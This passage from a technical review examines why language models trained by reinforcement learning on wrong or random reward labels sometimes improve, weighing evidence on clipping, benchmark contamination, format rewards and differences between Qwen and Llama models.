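Rahman and colleagues went through their data about 15 times, compared with three times for Zhu and Kang, so each wrong answer had more opportunities to do harm. But they used a learning rate of one millionth, a fifth of Zhu and Kang's, and added a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Zhu and Kang left out. If the distance a policy moves is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate, their 496 steps correspond to only about 100 of Zhu and Kang's. The model that Zhu and Kang trained on nothing but wrong answers was still improving after 100 steps. The conversion is crude, since the models and group sizes differ,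 but it suggests that Rahman and colleagues may have stopped training before the worst of the damage.

Some of the answers counted as wrong in the 70% result may also have been correct. Rahman and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their checker rejected it, but Zhu and Kang discarded 16.4% of a similar collection because those answers were correct. At that rate, the true share of wrong answers would be about 59% rather than 70%.

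### What the differences in set-up don't explain

Given these differences, the two claims don't contradict each other. Nobody has varied the differences one at a time, so how much each one contributes is unknown. Training on Zhu and Kang's wrong answers with the lower learning rate, or filtering their problems by difficulty, would help show this.

The disagreement about low noise is harder to explain. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, 10% noise lowered the score by 1.5 points compared with clean training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the score by 6.3 points compared with a run that already had 10% noise of the harmless kind. Yang and colleagues used the low learning rate and the same small penalty for drift as Rahman and colleagues, so one would expect less damage. The larger drop might be because they had far fewer problems or because their wrong answers never went out of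 date, but it's impossible to tell with one score per setting.

The results near 100% are also inconsistent. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained only on fixed wrong answers, finished at about its starting level on MATH-500, although J was zero or negative on every problem. With renewed wrong answers, Qwen3-4B-Base fell well below its starting level at 90%. Renewal may well explain the difference, since it ensures that some mistake always earns a reward. However, Wilson and colleagues found that current majority answers gave an update closer to the clean one than outdated majority answers did, which suggests that renewal can also help. The two findings may be compatible, because Wilson and colleagues' labels included many right answers, while Yang and colleagues inserted only wrong ones. The models also differ in how much they improve from learning to present an answer properly, and that alone could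 keep one of them above its starting level.

Chance could explain the smaller discrepancies. Gupta and Joshi warn that several central results in this field rest on a single training run, and that Qwen2.5-Math had probably already been trained on problems from MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Zhu and Kang partly avoid the second issue by including AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after the model's last update.

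### Real annotation errors in database queries

The wrong answers discussed so far were all inserted on purpose, but Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made, in a task called text-to-SQL. The model answers a plain-English question about a database by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. Before submitting, it can run queries and use the results to revise them. The reward is 1 if the submitted query returns the same result as the reference query, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the model leaves out the required tags around its solution.

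Researchers took 600 random training items from BIRD, a widely used collection in which earlier audits had found many errors. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty item, a second checked it, and another settled any disagreement. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. They then trained the same models separately on the original and corrected sets, for ten passes each, and tested them on 498 other BIRD questions, 161 of which the data company Arcwise had corrected.

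The five models were Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 685 billion parameters. All five did worse after training on the original items, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The smallest gap is about 28 questions, and five gaps in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. Gupta and Joshi note that the models trained in this literature rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, so this is unusually good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model from wrong reference answers.

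The gap at 62% real errors is at least as large as the mathematics curve would suggest, given that training with 50% wrong answers lowered the MATH-500 score by just over three points. But the two percentages aren't equivalent, because a faulty reference query sometimes returns the right result anyway, and the reward is then correct. When the query returns a wrong result, the model may or may not be able to reproduce the annotator's misreading. The 62% is therefore an unknown mixture of harmless errors, plausible errors that the model can reproduce, and errors that it can't.

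Annotators may also repeat the same misreading across many questions, in which case their errors would add up like the errors described earlier that follow a shared rule. A model could then learn the misreading and lose points for it on the corrected test. This is a guess, since Zhu and Kang didn't sort the errors by kind. They also tested only the original and corrected versions, so the experiment measures the harm from one real answer key but doesn't show how many errors training can tolerate. Only 228 of the 600 items needed no correction, and a larger dataset with the same error rate might do less harm because it would give models more correct answers to learn from.

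## Why training on wholly wrong labels once seemed to work

Zhu and Kang were responding to an earlier result that made correct reference answers seem almost unnecessary. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems whose reference answers were all supposed to be wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct answers. When they assigned each reward by coin flip, accuracy still rose by 21.4 points.

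Each wrong label was the untrained model's most common answer across several sampled solutions to a problem. The training set included only problems where that answer disagreed with the dataset's, so the labels were wrong but highly plausible. Training used GRPO with 64 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The untrained model scored 49.4%.

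| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 after 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's majority answer, right or wrong | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Matching the correct answer to one repeated problem | – | 26.0 |
| Matching a majority answer marked wrong | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Putting anything in a box (format reward) | 22.0 | 13.8 |

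Training on correct answers added 15.3 points on AIME 2024, while wrong labels, coin flips and the format reward each added about 10. Wrong labels also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. The effect mostly disappeared outside the Qwen family. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct answers, and Llama models generally gained little or got worse with wrong labels or coin flips.

Wrong labels and coin-flip rewards need separate explanations. A reward for matching a wrong label still depends on what the model writes, so it can teach the model something useful, such as finishing with a readable answer. A coin-flip reward does not depend on the solution, so it should not move the policy in any consistent direction.

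### Some of the wrong labels were right

Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 labels from the same supposedly wrong set and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In other cases, the checker had treated two equal expressions as different.

They then checked the whole set in four stages:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, given the problem and the dataset's own answer.
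2. Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong label with each answer on the list.
3. GPT-5 judged the labels that had not matched, to catch equivalent answers written in a different form.
4. The researchers inspected 100 random cases by hand, added any error patterns to the judge's instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems, so the original set must have contained about 2,500 correct labels. That many could clearly matter, since a single correct answer can produce most of the usual gain in a Qwen2.5-Math model.

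The procedure can safely remove too many labels, because discarding a wrong one only makes the set smaller, but missing a correct one would leave it in the set. The judge made no errors in the last manual sample of 100, so its error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. However, the first sample is hard to reconcile with the final figure of 16.4% correct labels. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, or the procedure may have missed some correct labels.

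With the remaining labels, the model scored nine points lower on MATH-500 than with clean training and did no better than with a format reward. In the original experiment, training on wrong labels had produced a MATH-500 score within five points of training on correct ones and 10.3 points above the format reward.

This is good evidence that the correct labels helped, but it doesn't show how much. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times higher than Shao and colleagues did, and their main comparison has no run on the unfiltered labels, so some of the larger gap may come from the training settings. The comparison with the format reward also depends on when training stops. After 150 steps in the original experiment, wrong labels led by only 2.2 points, or 11 problems. Most of their later lead came from a decline in the format-reward run.

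It isn't obvious that 2,500 correct labels should outweigh nearly 13,000 wrong ones. The average J is positive only if fewer than about 20% of wrong solutions match a wrong label. The labels were the model's most common answers, so the share could easily be higher. The correct labels would still have an advantage if their updates reinforced one another while the updates from wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority votes.

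Mislabelling can explain only the result with wrong labels, because the coin-flip reward used no labels.

### A low starting point

Shao and colleagues suggested two other ways wrong labels might help. Many wrong answers may be close to the right ones, in which case the reward would reinforce largely correct reasoning. A rollout also has to end in a readable answer to match any label, so a wrong label partly works as a format reward. Zhu and Kang's results fit the second suggestion well, since truly wrong labels did no better than a format reward.

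Rewarding format alone can greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained the model on 17,000 DeepScaleR problems and rewarded only proper formatting. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 50.8% to 72.6%, compared with 74.6% when they rewarded correct answers. The two rewards produced similar accuracy for about the first 15 steps, when most of the improvement occurred.

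The same reward raised the score of Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model from the Mistral family, only from 51.4% to 52.0%, while training with correct answers raised it to 61.8%. So a model with a similar initial score can have much less to gain from presentation.

Even without training, a different prompt can recover much of Qwen's lost accuracy. When Shao and colleagues put "lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text, before each problem, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%. That is only two points below its score after 300 steps of training on coin flips. The share of solutions with a readable answer rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so most of the improvement must have come from some other change in how the model solved the problems.

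Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by removing the chat template, the markers that present a problem as a user's message. The base model had not been trained on conversations, and the template lowered its accuracy considerably. Most of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

If a model's starting score is artificially low, a gain of 20 points is little evidence of how much mathematics it has learned, whether the rewards came from wrong labels or coin flips. The low starting score shows only that the model already had ability that the score didn't reflect, and doesn't explain how random rewards could bring it out.

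### Test problems seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues argue that the model was largely recalling what it had memorized. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and asked them to continue the text. The table shows how often the continuation reproduced the missing part exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
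| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Reasoning ability can't plausibly explain this difference, because a problem missing its last 40% often doesn't contain enough information to solve it. Qwen could not complete any of the AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problems, which appeared after the Qwen2.5 models.

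This is strong evidence that the model had seen many of the test problems before. Shao and colleagues' results are also what one would expect if memory mattered. Wrong labels and coin flips added about ten points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 the rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

But even if a model has seen a problem before, that doesn't prove that training raised its score by helping it recall the answer. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. Each is an expression built from integers between 0 and 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems that took five steps to calculate, tested it on another 300, and repeated the experiment with ten-step problems.

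With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best result among 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and wrong majority answers produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Inverting the correct reward made performance collapse. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve steadily.

The correct reward had an advantage in this comparison. Long decimal answers are so hard to get exactly right that Wu and colleagues gave partial credit:

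$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer off by 0.5 earns about 0.75, and one off by 100 still earns about 0.49. The random and wrong-label rewards were always 0 or 1.

Long decimal answers also make wrong labels hard to match. If the model's mistakes are scattered across thousands of possible decimals, even its most common wrong answer may rarely recur. The model would then almost never produce the label, so the label should have little effect, whether or not the model has seen the problem before. The failure of wrong labels on RandomCalculation is therefore weak evidence for contamination.

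This objection doesn't apply to the random-reward result, because a coin flip produces rewards regardless of the answers. The result is consistent with contamination, but also with training strengthening some habit that helps with competition problems and not with long arithmetic.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memory effect inside the model and identifies layers that it associates with a switch from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes much of what needs proving, since a model could also start getting questions right for other reasons.

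Contamination can't fully explain the gains from training without correct answers, because Xin and colleagues also report considerable gains on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench from a reward based only on format and length. That reward carried some information about the quality of a solution, though, so the result doesn't show that random rewards would also work on those benchmarks.

### Writing code without running it

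Shao and colleagues' own explanation is that training strengthens a useful habit from pretraining. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it had no means of running it. It wrote out the program and then predicted the output itself. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those in words alone. (One of their tables gives 35%, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

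The share of solutions with code rose to about 90% or more with every spurious reward. This took about 15 steps with wrong labels or the format reward, and the increase was slower with coin flips. On average across the rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of its gain. With correct labels, however, code became more common at first and then less common as the model got better at solving problems in words.

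Two further experiments support a causal role for code. Starting every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for simply using the word "python" also improved its accuracy.

But when Shao and colleagues rewarded a match with a wrong label only if the solution contained no Python, the model gained as much as before on MATH-500, though less on AMC and AIME. The format reward stopped working under the same restriction. So wrong labels can raise the MATH-500 score without the coding habit. The researchers suggest that other habits, such as avoiding repetition, may also contribute.

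The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its solutions but was right more often without it. Training on wrong labels improved this model and made it use code less often. This fits the broader claim that training can bring out whichever method works better for a model, but that claim is harder to test if the better method may differ between models.

### How clipping could favour common habits

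A habit can explain what the model learned, but not how random rewards reinforced it. Shao and colleagues proposed that the training signal comes from clipping, GRPO's limit on how much an update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word).

Their training used each batch of 1,024 rollouts for eight successive updates. After the first update, the policy no longer matches the one that produced the rollouts. GRPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its old one and, once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, ignores any gradient that would push the ratio further out.

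For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which it can never reach because a probability can't exceed 1. For a token with an old probability of 0.02, the limit is 0.024, which a small change can exceed. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but clipping restricts increases only for the rare one. Over many updates, this could make common behaviour more common.

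The argument assumes that rewards are independent of what the model writes, so it applies to coin-flip rewards but doesn't directly apply to wrong labels. With wrong labels, the average advantages favor some responses over others even without clipping.

Changing the probability of a reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1% still produced gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. A probability of zero produced no change, as expected. In a more important test, Shao and colleagues removed clipping. They did this directly in one set of runs, and in two others by changing the batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts produced only one update. None of the three sets improved meaningfully on average.

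The runs with different batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates as the original runs, so they may have had less time to improve. The runs with clipping switched off made as many updates as the original runs, but their results varied widely, and some still reached high accuracy.

The original version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation and adds that gains from random rewards need not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

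### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards under nearly the same settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved without clipping, and in some runs got worse with it. Stricter clipping limits did not prevent success, and the successful runs all ended near 70% on MATH-500.

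They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This does not rule out clipping as the explanation. With coin-flip rewards, the ordinary part has no consistent direction and largely cancels out over time, while a clipping bias always favours common tokens and can accumulate even if it is much smaller at each step. The successful runs without clipping are stronger evidence against the explanation, because they show that a model can improve when this bias is absent.

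Those successes don't directly contradict Shao and colleagues, who also saw some unclipped runs improve. The disagreement is about whether such runs improve on average or only by luck. Each setting had only a handful of runs, and their results differed so much that either could be true.

In place of clipping, Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models suffer less from random rewards. Suppose that c of the G rollouts in a group are right. With correct rewards, the right rollouts' rewards exceed the group mean by a total of

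$$c\left(1-\frac{c}{G}\right)$$

On average, coin flips reduce this total to zero, so no signal favouring right answers remains, however strong the model is. The expected loss is also symmetrical. In a group of 16, it is 3 whether 12 rollouts are right or only four are. The calculation may help explain why some training curves fluctuate more than others, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

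The experiments are more informative than this model. Without clipping, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of coin-flip training, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. On harder training problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without meaningful progress, while the distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B improved early on.

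Chen and colleagues conclude that neither the Qwen family nor contamination is essential. The first conclusion has some independent support, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two of its tasks. But QwQ-32B is a poor example of a model from outside the family, because it comes from the Qwen team. The second conclusion is weaker, because they describe the distilled Llama as coming from an uncontaminated family in one place but write elsewhere that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

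The distilled Llama may also have started from an artificially low score. Models of this kind write long solutions, which a length limit can cut off. Xin and colleagues list a related 7-billion-parameter model at 60.1% on MATH-500 with a limit of about 3,000 tokens and 88.1% with about 8,000. Chen and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, which might still have cut off some solutions before the final answer. Training could then have raised the score just by making solutions shorter, a possibility Chen and colleagues don't test.

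### What remains disputed

It is still unclear how much each of several causes contributed to the gain on MATH-500 from training on wrong labels. Some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, and even wrong ones can teach the model to finish with a readable answer. The model was also partly familiar with the test problems, which may have made the gain larger than it would have been on new problems. Training on the filtered and unfiltered labels with identical settings, and testing on recent problems, would separate these effects much better than the existing comparisons do.

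Researchers still disagree about whether rewarding answers by coin flip reliably improves reasoning. Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards did not consistently improve it and sometimes made it worse. They attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. But they also used a different training set, a learning rate one fifth as high, smaller batches and a limit of 1,024 tokens per solution, and any of these changes could explain why they found no consistent gain.

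The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. A format reward is a more useful control for measuring tolerance to wrong reference answers. It can add more than 20 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a large improvement over the untrained model does not show that the answer key contributed anything.

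## Why the same noise level spares one model and harms another

When half of the reference answers are plausible mistakes, Qwen models keep most of their gains on mathematics while Llama models deteriorate. Llama also collapsed at a rate of reward flips that Qwen tolerated. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model learned before reinforcement learning, rather than to the model family itself. Qwen2.5-Math had seen an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, and Llama had seen nothing comparable. The researchers identify two signs of a fragile model, a training reward that stops rising early and written reasoning that often doesn't support the model's answers.

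### How soon the training reward stops rising

To compare models, Rahman and colleagues trained each one on only eight problems with correct reference answers. A batch has 64 places, so every problem appears eight times per step and gets 64 rollouts. They define the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the whole run:

$$t_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\,t : \bar r_t \ge 0.99\,\max_s \bar r_s\,\}$$

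The search for the saturation step leaves out the last 50 of the 496 steps.

| Training problems | Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 points |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 points |
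| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 points |
| Graph tasks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 21.0 points |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 9.1 points |

Once nearly every rollout earns a reward, nearly every advantage is zero and the model can learn little more from the eight problems. In the mathematics runs, training past this saturation step added at most 1.5 points on MATH-500. Up to that step, the small set did as well as the large one, and models training on 2,048 problems were on average about a point behind on the mathematics benchmarks when the eight-problem runs saturated. Llama learned the eight answers within 55 steps and then had nothing more to gain from them, so it was not unusually slow to learn. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and kept improving on new problems for most of that time.

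The connection with noise is indirect, because these runs had no wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues observe that the model-subject pairs that saturate early on clean data generally also tolerate less noise. They attribute this to memorization. A model that can attach an answer to a problem without deriving it can learn a wrong reference answer as easily as a right one. Consistent with this, Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost identically at every noise level, unlike the other pairs' rewards.

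The saturation step is a cruder predictor than this account suggests. It separates Qwen from Llama but doesn't rank the Qwen models by their gains on MATH-500, where the general-purpose model saturated earlier and gained more. (A second table in the paper lists that model's gain as 42.6 points instead of 32.1, which widens the gap.) Qwen2.5-Math-7B on graph tasks also fits poorly. It saturated at step 150, close to Qwen2.5-1.5B on science and later than the step-100 cutoff Rahman and colleagues use for rapid saturation. Yet Qwen deteriorated from 50% noise on graph tasks and kept its gains at 70% on science. All three model-task pairs that saturated before step 100 involve Llama models, so the measure may do little more than reflect the model family.

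The saturation step is also defined relative to each run's own maximum reward. A model whose reward barely rises can reach 99% of that maximum almost immediately, so an early saturation step can mean either quick memorization or no learning.

### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues call a solution faithful if its written reasoning contains what is needed to justify the final answer and is consistent with it, whether or not the answer is right. A solution to the divisor problem that miscounts the common divisors as 64 and boxes 64 is faithful, but one that counts 48 and then boxes 64 is not.

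OpenAI's o3 model, acting as the judge, reads the problem and the solution and identifies the final answer and the main line of reasoning. It gives 1 to a coherent derivation, 0.5 to a relevant one with serious gaps, and 0 to an answer that contradicts the reasoning or looks like a guess. At each selected point in training, o3 scores 16 solutions to each of eight training problems.

The researchers compared o3 with two other judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 between o3 and GPT-OSS-20B and 0.65 between o3 and Gemini 3 Flash. This agreement is decent, but the check used only solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The argument depends on Llama's solutions, and it is unknown whether the judges would agree as well about those.

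On mathematics, a much smaller share of Llama's correct answers followed from its reasoning than of Qwen's. A lack of variety doesn't explain this. GPT-4o compared pairs of solutions and sorted them into clusters by strategy, and Rahman and colleagues computed a diversity score from the clusters:

$$D = \frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

where K is the number of clusters and $p_i$ the share of solutions in cluster i. On the eight training problems, Llama scored higher than Qwen after saturation, although it did worse on new problems. When the researchers counted only faithful solutions, Llama's advantage disappeared, because most of its varied solutions didn't support their answers.

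Another reason to distrust raw diversity is that its formula measures how evenly solutions are spread over the strategies, not how many strategies there are. If 16 solutions split evenly between two strategies, D is 1. If 13 use one strategy and the other three each use a different one, D is only 0.33, even though there are four strategies.

Faithfulness distinguishes the model families only on mathematics. On science, nearly all correct answers had supporting reasoning for every model, and on graph tasks Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama were about equal. Rahman and colleagues therefore rely on the diversity of faithful solutions, which was higher for the better model in all three subjects. This measure is more convincing as a way to rank models than as a way to predict how much noise they tolerate, since Qwen scored higher than Llama on graph tasks and still deteriorated at 50% noise.

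### Retraining Llama before reinforcement learning

Rahman and colleagues tested whether earlier training makes the difference by varying it. They continued pretraining the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical web text from Nemotron-CC-Math. They then fine-tuned both the original base model and the further-trained one on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, using two methods. The first trained the model to imitate long reasoning traces followed by a solution, and the second trained it to imitate only the solution. The solution was usually a short worked explanation, so the second method left out the exploratory thinking but still included some reasoning.

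This gave four versions, and the ordinary Instruct model served as a fifth for comparison. Each of the five then went through separate reinforcement learning runs on eight problems with correct answers, on majority-vote labels, and on labels of which 70% were plausible wrong answers. The limit on solution length rose from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens to make room for the traces.

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Eight correct problems | Majority-vote labels | 70% wrong answers |
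|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, then traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |
| Continued pretraining, then solutions only | Little or none | Little or none | Modest gain |
| Base, then traces | Modest gain | Modest gain | No meaningful gain |
| Base, then solutions only | None, or a decline | None, or a decline | None, or a decline |
| Instruct | None, or a decline | None, or a decline | None, or a decline |

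Rahman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on reasoning traces is necessary and that continued pretraining amplifies its effect. The runs on eight problems and on majority votes fit that conclusion, but in the runs with 70% noise, only the two versions with continued pretraining improved. Mathematical pretraining therefore seems necessary for tolerating wrong reference answers, and fine-tuning on traces seems to amplify its effect.

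### How far this shows a cause

The experiment is much better evidence than a comparison of Qwen with Llama, because all four retrained versions have the same architecture and original pretraining. It shows that training before reinforcement learning can turn a model that fails at 70% noise into one that improves, but it doesn't establish that faithfulness caused the change.

Fine-tuning on traces raised faithfulness compared with fine-tuning on solutions only. But the base model fine-tuned on traces still gained nothing meaningful at 70% noise, so more faithful reasoning wasn't enough. Traces also change how long a model writes, how it checks its work and probably how many problems it can solve. They also provided more training, roughly 1 billion tokens compared with 0.27 billion for the solutions. Rahman and colleagues treat this difference as negligible next to the 52 billion tokens of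 continued pretraining, which is reasonable for the versions that had it but not for the two that didn't. A more direct test of faithfulness would be to fine-tune on traces with answers swapped between problems, which would keep the length and style but break the link between reasoning and answer.

The comparison also lacks a run on the full problem set with correct answers. Without one, we can't distinguish a model's tolerance to noise from its general ability to learn by reinforcement. The Instruct model didn't improve in this set-up even when trained on eight problems with correct answers, so there was little gain to lose when most answers were wrong.

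Experiments with correct reference answers support the more general claim that earlier training prepares a model for reinforcement learning, though they don't directly test the effect of wrong ones. *OctoThinker* (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen's correct solutions grew steadily longer, while Llama typically gave a boxed answer before any reasoning and then repeated itself up to the limit of 4,096 tokens. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Llama models that received additional training on structured reasoning data went on to perform comparably to stronger Qwen base models.

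### Other differences between the families

A low success rate at the start can prevent learning even when every reward is correct. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Qwen2-7B began with a success rate of 3.5% and improved after a delay, while Qwen2-1.5B began at 0.3% and largely failed. Wrong reference answers would presumably make it harder still to learn from such a low starting rate.

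This can't easily explain the contrast that Rahman and colleagues found, because their filter matched problem difficulty to each model. Each model should therefore begin at about 50% on a full set and about 28% on an eight-problem set, which takes one problem from each difficulty level starting with the hardest. Llama's problems may have been easier in absolute terms, but the difficulty relative to each model's ability was about the same.

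Starting accuracy doesn't explain the collapse under flipped rewards either. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated the flipped rewards although it also started with a very low score. They note, however, that Llama did worse than Qwen even with correct rewards.

Familiarity with the benchmarks could make Qwen look more tolerant on mathematics than it is. Qwen was less tolerant on the graph tasks, which are computer-generated, so it is unlikely to have seen those exact puzzles. Either familiarity with the problems or knowledge of the subject could explain the difference. Retraining Llama doesn't fully settle the matter, because the 52 billion tokens of mathematics from the web could include test problems. However, the version with continued pretraining and traces also did best on 50 hard science problems, which is hard to explain by exposure to mathematics benchmarks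 alone.

The models also differed in instruction tuning. Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen models without it to Llama models with it, because the Llama base models didn't reliably follow the answer format. Instruction tuning may contribute to Llama's problems, but they don't depend on it. The base version of Llama also did badly in *OctoThinker*, and fine-tuning it only on solutions didn't help at 70% noise.

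Wilson and colleagues found that clean gradient updates from separate halves of the problems were less similar on Llama than on Qwen, which might matter more. Their cosine was 0.61 to 0.84 on the Qwen models but only 0.37 to 0.44 on the two Llama models. The Llama measurements used more problems than those on two of the three Qwen models, so a shortage of problems doesn't explain the gap. If updates from correct answers to different problems have less in common, it takes a larger batch for their shared direction to outweigh unrelated errors. The same wrong answers could then harm Llama more, even if its errors were no more aligned than Qwen's.

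This may be the same phenomenon that Rahman and colleagues describe, because a model that memorizes answers one problem at a time would learn little from one problem that helps with another. The gradient measurements can't show whether this is a cause or a symptom, and the Llama models measured were again instruction-tuned.

When two models are trained with the same algorithm and learning rate, noise may harm one more because those settings suit the other better. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. That experiment left out the usual clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. But changing the algorithm doesn't reliably remove the damage. Zhu and Kang tried several improved versions of GRPO at 50% noise, and none raised the score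 on every benchmark by more than 2 points.

Llama can also deteriorate without any noise. In the programming experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Llama 3.1 8B trained with correct rewards peaked at 65.8% of unit tests after about 59 steps, then fell to 50.5%. With flips on 10% of groups, it peaked at 65.1% and ended at 54.2%. Looking only at the noisy run could therefore lead someone to blame the flips for a decline that also occurred without them.

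### Larger models and other families

There is little evidence beyond small Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that train a model with imperfect rewards, and 44 of them use Qwen. The usual comparison is Llama, so "other families" often means only Llama, which was already difficult to train.

GLM4 9B, from a third family, is an exception. In the same programming experiments, its best score was 90.5% with correct rewards and 90.0% with 10% group flips, so a model doesn't have to be a Qwen to tolerate mild noise. This is weak evidence about persistent wrong answers in mathematics. Yang and colleagues' run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is more relevant, because that model still improved slightly on average with 50% plausible wrong answers. It had already learned from long reasoning traces, which fits the idea that earlier training matters more than family, but this is only one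 run.

Researchers have tested the effect of model size even less. Rahman and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama transferred what it learned to other subjects better than the 3-billion one, but still saturated earlier than Qwen. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* initially found that Qwen3 4B scored higher than Qwen3 8B at a 40% flip rate, 80.4% to 76.9%. Additional runs raised the 8B model's average to about 81.7%, putting it ahead.

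Newer work hasn't yet shown whether larger models tolerate more errors than smaller ones. *DE-Venus* (2026) again found that performance deteriorated sharply when 90% of the reference answers were plausible but wrong, but it used Qwen3-4B-Base, the same model as Yang and colleagues. Controlled experiments with such answers in mathematics seem to have used models no larger than about 8 billion parameters. Zhu and Kang's database experiment used much larger models, but it doesn't answer the question either.

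## Whether the policy learns to reproduce the wrong answers

A wrong answer key could teach a policy errors in three ways. If the right answer to a problem is 12 but the stored answer is 10, the policy may learn to answer 10 on that problem. It may also become more confident in mistakes it already made, on this problem and on others. Finally, if the stored answer is 10 because the key leaves out both endpoints in every counting problem, the policy may start leaving them out too, even on problems it has never seen.

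Learning a wrong rule that carries over to new problems would matter most, because people rarely need a model to answer its training problems. This possibility also has the least evidence, because the experiments on mathematics answer keys have planted mistakes that weren't designed to follow a common rule.

### Giving the stored answer on the corrupted problem

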